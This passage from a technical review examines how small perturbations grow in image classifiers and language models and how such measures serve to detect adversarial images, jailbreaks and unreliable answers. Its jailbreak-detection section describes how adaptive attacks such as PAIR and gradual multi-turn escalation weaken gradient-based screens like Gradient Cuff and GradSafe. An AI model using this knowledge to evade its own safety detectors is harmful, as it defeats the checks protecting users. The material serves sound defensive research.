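| Lyapunov exponents of pixels | Regularity of the pixel sequence | Image only | In some versions | No runs | Up to twelve | Not in the original studies |
| Masking and repair | Drift after repeated damage | Gradients, inpainting model | Yes | Several gradients and repairs | Six | No |
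| Path through the layers | Unusual changes between layers | Hidden layers | In some versions | Often one run | Up to eight | Yes; mixed results |
| Effort to change the label | Nearness of another label | Gradients | Not for Zhang and colleagues' version | Up to ten gradient steps | Four | Yes; held up with many false alarms |
| Second trained network | Support for the predicted label | Classifier and training images | Yes | Two runs | Four | Yes; caught 39% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |

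A detector that reads a classifier's hidden states may stop working when the owner replaces that classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this by adapting an existing detector to the new network.

Running time varies widely between detectors. On CIFAR-10, *Learning to Verify* takes about 0.4 milliseconds per image and Zhang and colleagues' basic detector takes about 71 milliseconds, though these timings come from different hardware and networks.

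### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million images, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean images flags 95 attacks and 49,995 clean images. Only about 0.2% of the images it flags are attacks.

For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. At that rate, a detector would raise about one false alarm on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, too few to set the threshold reliably. Most papers report false alarm rates of 1% to 5%, which are easier to measure but far too high for such a service.

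Balanced test sets overstate how often a detector's flags would be correct when attacks are rare. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), half of the test images are adversarial and the target false alarm rate is 2%. If a detector catches 95% of attacks at that rate, 98% of its flags on this test set are correct. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

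A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 3.5% of images flagged by both would be attacks. Sensitivity measured at the output probabilities and low confidence often rank images almost identically, so combining them would help much less.

A 95% detection rate also offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the attacker will more likely than not succeed within 14 attempts. Blocking an account after a few flags would reduce that risk, but it would also block many innocent users.

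### Sending doubtful inputs to a person

Sensitivity scores are more useful for finding ordinary mistakes than for finding attacks, because mistakes are much more common. In the two-cloud classifier with centres four units apart, flagging every input with an expansion above 0.5 catches 68% of its mistakes. About 30% of the flagged inputs are mistakes, compared with one attack in every 527 flags in the earlier example. Low confidence would select the same inputs in this model, so a sensitivity score is worth the extra computation only where it finds mistakes that low confidence misses.

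The benefit of human review depends on the reviewer knowing more than the classifier. A person can often recognize a badly written digit that confuses a network, but has no advantage if the image is truly ambiguous. The threshold should also be set according to how many cases reviewers can handle.

Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for flagged uploads in content moderation and a second identity check for face recognition. Those services can tolerate a delay. Morimoto and colleagues point out that rejecting an altered stop sign is not enough for a car, because the car still has to stop. They propose attacking the flagged image again until its label changes, which often restores the original label.

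## Perturbation growth in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't change slightly; it can only be replaced by another. But the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount, so researchers study small changes by altering the embeddings or later hidden states. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so no typed text could produce them. Replacing a word changes the embeddings much more, and the Jacobian may predict the effect poorly.

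Language models also have two kinds of time. One is depth, as in an image classifier. The other is generation, in which the model adds one token to the text after each pass and runs again on the longer text. Generation uses the same network at every step and can continue for thousands of steps, so it is closer to an ordinary dynamical system than depth is. A perturbation can grow in one kind of time and shrink in the other.

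### Growth through the layers

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention lets each token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens. An MLP block, a small fully connected network, then processes each state separately. Normalization rescales the state before each part, and a residual connection adds the part's output back to the state.

In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2-14B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent is like the FTLE, but it measures the growth of one chosen change instead of the change that grows most. They altered a single number in the hidden state, by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. They checked whether each number in the next layer's output changed by more or less than the original alteration. Most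 changes shrank in the early layers and grew in the later ones.

The evidence comes from one example sentence, "Cats are animals". Comparing numbers one at a time can also hide growth. Suppose a change of 0.01 to one number alters all 5,120 numbers in the next state by 0.005. Each comparison would give a ratio of 0.5, which looks like shrinkage, but the Euclidean length of the change would have grown 36-fold. The hidden states also lengthened by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, or about eightfold in total, so a change that grew at that rate would stay the same fraction of the state.

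In another test, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but the test disturbs every layer, so it can't show whether a change made only at the start would grow.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how each part of a layer affects a small perturbation. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model that writes a chain of thought before answering, and repeated the layer measurements on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct.

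| Part | Effect on a small change |
|---|---|
| Attention | Expansion above 1 at every layer, rising roughly with the square root of the number of tokens |
| MLP block | Expansion above 1 at every layer; random changes also grow on average, except in the first few layers |
| Normalization | Removes the part of the change that points along the state, and divides the rest by the state's root-mean-square value |
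| Residual connection | Carries the whole change forward, including the part that normalization removes |

Attention computes weighted averages of transformed hidden states, and the weights determine how much each token draws on the others. If the weights were fixed, averaging could not enlarge a change beyond what the transformation does. The extra growth comes from the change's effect on the weights.

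Jaca and colleagues say normalization is stabilizing, but its effect depends on the size of the state. If the state's root-mean-square value is 4, normalization shrinks the change it doesn't remove to a quarter of its size. If the value is 0.1, it enlarges that change tenfold. They also say residual connections counteract expansion, although their analysis mainly shows that these connections preserve a change. The total change grows if the change in a part's output points the same way as the original change, and can shrink if it points the opposite way.

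When they followed a change through complete layers, it grew quickly in the first few, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. This is the reverse of the pattern in Qwen2-14B. The two studies used different models and different measures of size, so neither pattern is established as typical of language models. Growth in one part of a layer is also a poor predictor of growth across the whole layer, because the MLP blocks expanded changes more towards the final layers, where the overall change shrank.

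In the middle layers, the size of the change was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, so the Jacobian should predict it well. When the initial change was very small, rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic kept the resulting change above a minimum size.

### Growth across generated tokens

Jaca and colleagues studied generation by perturbing a prompt's embeddings with random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005. They used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, so that any difference between two generated texts came from the perturbations.

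In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and their hidden states sometimes moved closer together. Once the runs selected different tokens, the texts separated quickly. An exponential curve fitted these jumps poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded how many tokens the runs produced before they first differed.

That count depends on how close the top two logits are, as well as on the growth rate. Selecting a token is a classification, with a decision boundary wherever two tokens tie for the highest logit. If the top two logits are 5.00 and 4.99, a shift of 0.02 in the gap between them can change which token is selected, but if they are 5 and 3, the same shift has no effect. Two runs may therefore separate early, even if the perturbation grows slowly, because the text soon reaches a near tie.

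Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens attention could use. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, and with very short windows they separated almost at once. With medium windows, the model could generate enough identical tokens in both runs to push the altered prompt out of the window, and then the runs stayed together. With long windows, they separated after a delay. Attention therefore carries a change from the prompt into later text.

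### A loop without discrete tokens

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) avoids the jumps by never selecting a token. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one embedding *x*, and computes a probability *p*ₖ for each next token. The next *x* is the expected embedding, Σ *p*ₖ*e*ₖ, where *e*ₖ is the embedding of token *k*. The text never gets longer, so the same rule applies at every step. Some recent reasoning methods feed back similar averages, but ordinary chatbots do not.

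Jones ran this loop in 15 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Its two settings were the temperature *T*, which divides the logits before softmax, and the strength of a steering vector added to the hidden states. To estimate the exponent, Jones followed a second copy that started 10⁻⁶ away, resetting the distance after every step. A loop counted as chaotic if its exponent exceeded 0.001 and it did not repeat within 32 steps.

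Some settings produced endlessly repeating text and others produced chaos. In one map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering strength were chaotic by this test. In a random sample of 192 of these chaotic combinations, 143 were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Chaos also made results hard to reproduce. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the resulting rounding differences altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

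For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the Jacobian of one step is

(1/*T*) *ΣJ*,

where *J* is the Jacobian of the network up to its last hidden state and *Σ* is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the largest eigenvalue of *Σ* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared distance between their embeddings. As in the two-cloud classifier, confidence suppresses growth. At low temperature, one token usually takes nearly all the probability and *Σ* almost vanishes. At high temperature, the factor 1/*T* is small.

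The average log expansion per step is an upper bound on the Lyapunov exponent, but it can't be used to tell chaos from periodicity. In Jones's measurements, this average was positive for every loop, with a median of 2.98 for chaotic loops and 2.57 for periodic ones. The median Lyapunov exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30.

Like the product of layer norms, the bound is loose because successive steps need not stretch the same direction. Suppose one step multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 0.1, and the next multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 4. Each step has an expansion of 4, so the bound is ln 4, or 1.39. But the two steps together multiply both coordinates by 0.4, so every change shrinks and the exponent is −0.46.

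Multiplying the Jacobians of several steps before measuring the expansion reduces this error. In a sample of 24 loops, Jones found that the bound had the same sign as the exponent in 13 loops with blocks of one, two or four steps, and in 22 with blocks of 16. A prompt detector that added up the expansions of separate steps or layers would be subject to the same error.

### From typical behaviour to particular prompts

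These three studies describe how models respond to small changes in general, but none compares the Lyapunov exponents of adversarial and ordinary prompts. No published test appears to have used a Lyapunov exponent to flag adversarial prompts. Such a test would have to compare adversarial and ordinary prompts of the same length. If expansion rises with the square root of the number of tokens, attention would expand changes about twice as much in a 400-token prompt as in a 100-token one, whether or not either was an attack.

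Jones tested whether chaos predicts wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4,000 multiplication problems by ordinary sampling, and its accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts that made the feedback loop chaotic. The gap disappeared after Jones adjusted for the difficulty of the problems (estimate +0.15 points, 95% interval −1.4 to 1.7). The entropy of the first token's probabilities explained nearly all of the original gap, so here too the exponent added little to a simple measure of confidence.

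### Detecting jailbreaks with gradients

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse because of its safety training. Unlike an adversarial image, it need not be a slight alteration of a harmless input. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, lists gradient analysis among the ways to screen prompts before a model answers them.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, look for prompts whose chance of refusal changes sharply when the embeddings change:

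1. Generate ten responses and count the refusals, which they recognize by standard phrases. Reject the prompt if more than half are refusals.
2. Otherwise, add a small random vector to every token's embedding and generate ten more responses. Do this for ten random vectors.
3. Estimate the gradient of the refusal rate from the differences, and reject the prompt if the gradient is too long.

They chose the threshold so that the detector would reject at most about 5% of ordinary prompts. The test used 100 ordinary prompts and 100 harmful requests, each disguised by six kinds of jailbreak. The table compares their detector with LLaMA-Guard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content.

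| Detector | LLaMA-2, jailbreaks rejected | LLaMA-2, ordinary prompts rejected | Vicuna, jailbreaks rejected | Vicuna, ordinary prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Full method | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| LLaMA-Guard | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The gradient steps greatly improved detection, especially on Vicuna. The full method also beat SmoothLLM, which makes random edits to the prompt and combines the model's responses. SmoothLLM caught 76.3% of jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 and 41.3% on Vicuna. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) reports supporting evidence from Vicuna. Adding noise to the embeddings rarely made the model refuse ordinary prompts, but it had quite a different effect on jailbreaks.

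However, part of the measured gradient may be sampling noise. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and small changes to the embeddings have no effect. Two refusal rates based on ten responses each will still typically differ by about 0.2. Hu and colleagues divide this difference by 0.02, the scale of the random vectors, which gives an apparent slope of about 10. If the model never refuses the prompt, the apparent slope is zero. The gradient steps may therefore partly detect prompts that the model sometimes refuses. The full method needs up to 110 responses, so a natural baseline would be to generate all 110 from the original prompt and reject the prompt if a few of them are refusals.

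Hu and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. One, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. When they adapted it to evade the detector as well, the rejection rate on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of model and attack, the rate fell by at most about five percentage points.

GradSafe, an earlier detector, pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to a selected set of weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts, so it depends on the gradient's direction, not its length. The method needs one backward pass and no generated text.

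Sheta, Deuja and colleagues tested GradSafe on conversations, where an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026). They scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from artificial ordinary conversations with an AUC of 0.98, but the AUC fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real ordinary conversations. A threshold set on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

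The result also depended on the attack and the model. Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. For 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUC was 0.50 when Sheta and colleagues scored each message separately. When they scored longer groups of messages, the attacks ranked below ordinary conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B, even the human-written attacks were nearly indistinguishable from ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues did not test attackers who optimized against the gradient score.

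Scoring single messages worked best on real conversations. Sheta and colleagues suggest this is because harmless messages dilute the gradient of a harmful one. But some messages are harmful only because of what came before them, so scoring each message alone may miss the attack.

Other recent detectors track how a model's internal state changes across tokens, without using gradients or Lyapunov exponents. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks the entropy of next-token predictions at a middle layer as the model reads a prompt. Average entropy is similar for safe prompts and jailbreaks, but entropy tends to rise or fall more steadily from token to token in jailbreaks. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks hidden states while the model writes its reply and compares them with regions associated with harmless and harmful instructions.

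### Predicting unreliable answers

In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a Jacobian to measure how stable a model's next-token prediction is. Their score is a chosen tolerance divided by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from the last hidden state to the token probabilities. It estimates how far that hidden state can move before the probabilities change by more than the tolerance. It doesn't measure how perturbations grow in earlier layers.

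The leading token can be easy to displace even when the score is high. Suppose every pair of token embeddings is one unit apart. The score is then five times as high when 100 tokens are equally likely as when only two are, because each of the 100 probabilities is small and changes slowly. Yet in both cases a tiny change can put a different token in the lead. On 309 varied prompts, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of competing tokens and −0.40 with the gap between the two leading logits. On 360 prompts with confident predictions, the correlation with the gap was 0.62. Liu and colleagues use the score to compare prompts and follow changes during generation, not to flag attacks.

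In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe takes in hidden states from three layers and a number measuring how strongly those states have been disturbed. Training penalizes the probe for becoming more confident as the disturbance increases.

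The next table gives results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as the area under the precision-recall curve in percent. A perfect probe would score 100, and the score for guessing depends on the share of answers that are correct.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 76.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 |
| Lyapunov probe | 83.1 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 65.5 |
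| Without the stability penalty | 78.1 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 62.5 |
| Without disturbed training data | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| One layer instead of three | 77.3 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 60.5 |

The penalty adds three to five points, but removing the disturbed data makes a clear difference only for Llama-3-8B. If the probes worked by learning how hidden states respond to disturbance, that data should matter more. The probes' confidence also falls smoothly as the disturbance grows, which Luan and colleagues take as evidence that the probes capture stability. But the penalty trains the probes to behave this way, so the smooth decline is weak evidence about the language model itself.

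The Lyapunov probe beat the ordinary one in 15 of 16 comparisons across four sets of questions and four language models. The average gain was 2.3 points, or 3.4%, although the paper gives 6.2%. The probes also depend on the kind of question they were trained on. Those trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 21 points lower on two other sets than probes trained on those sets.
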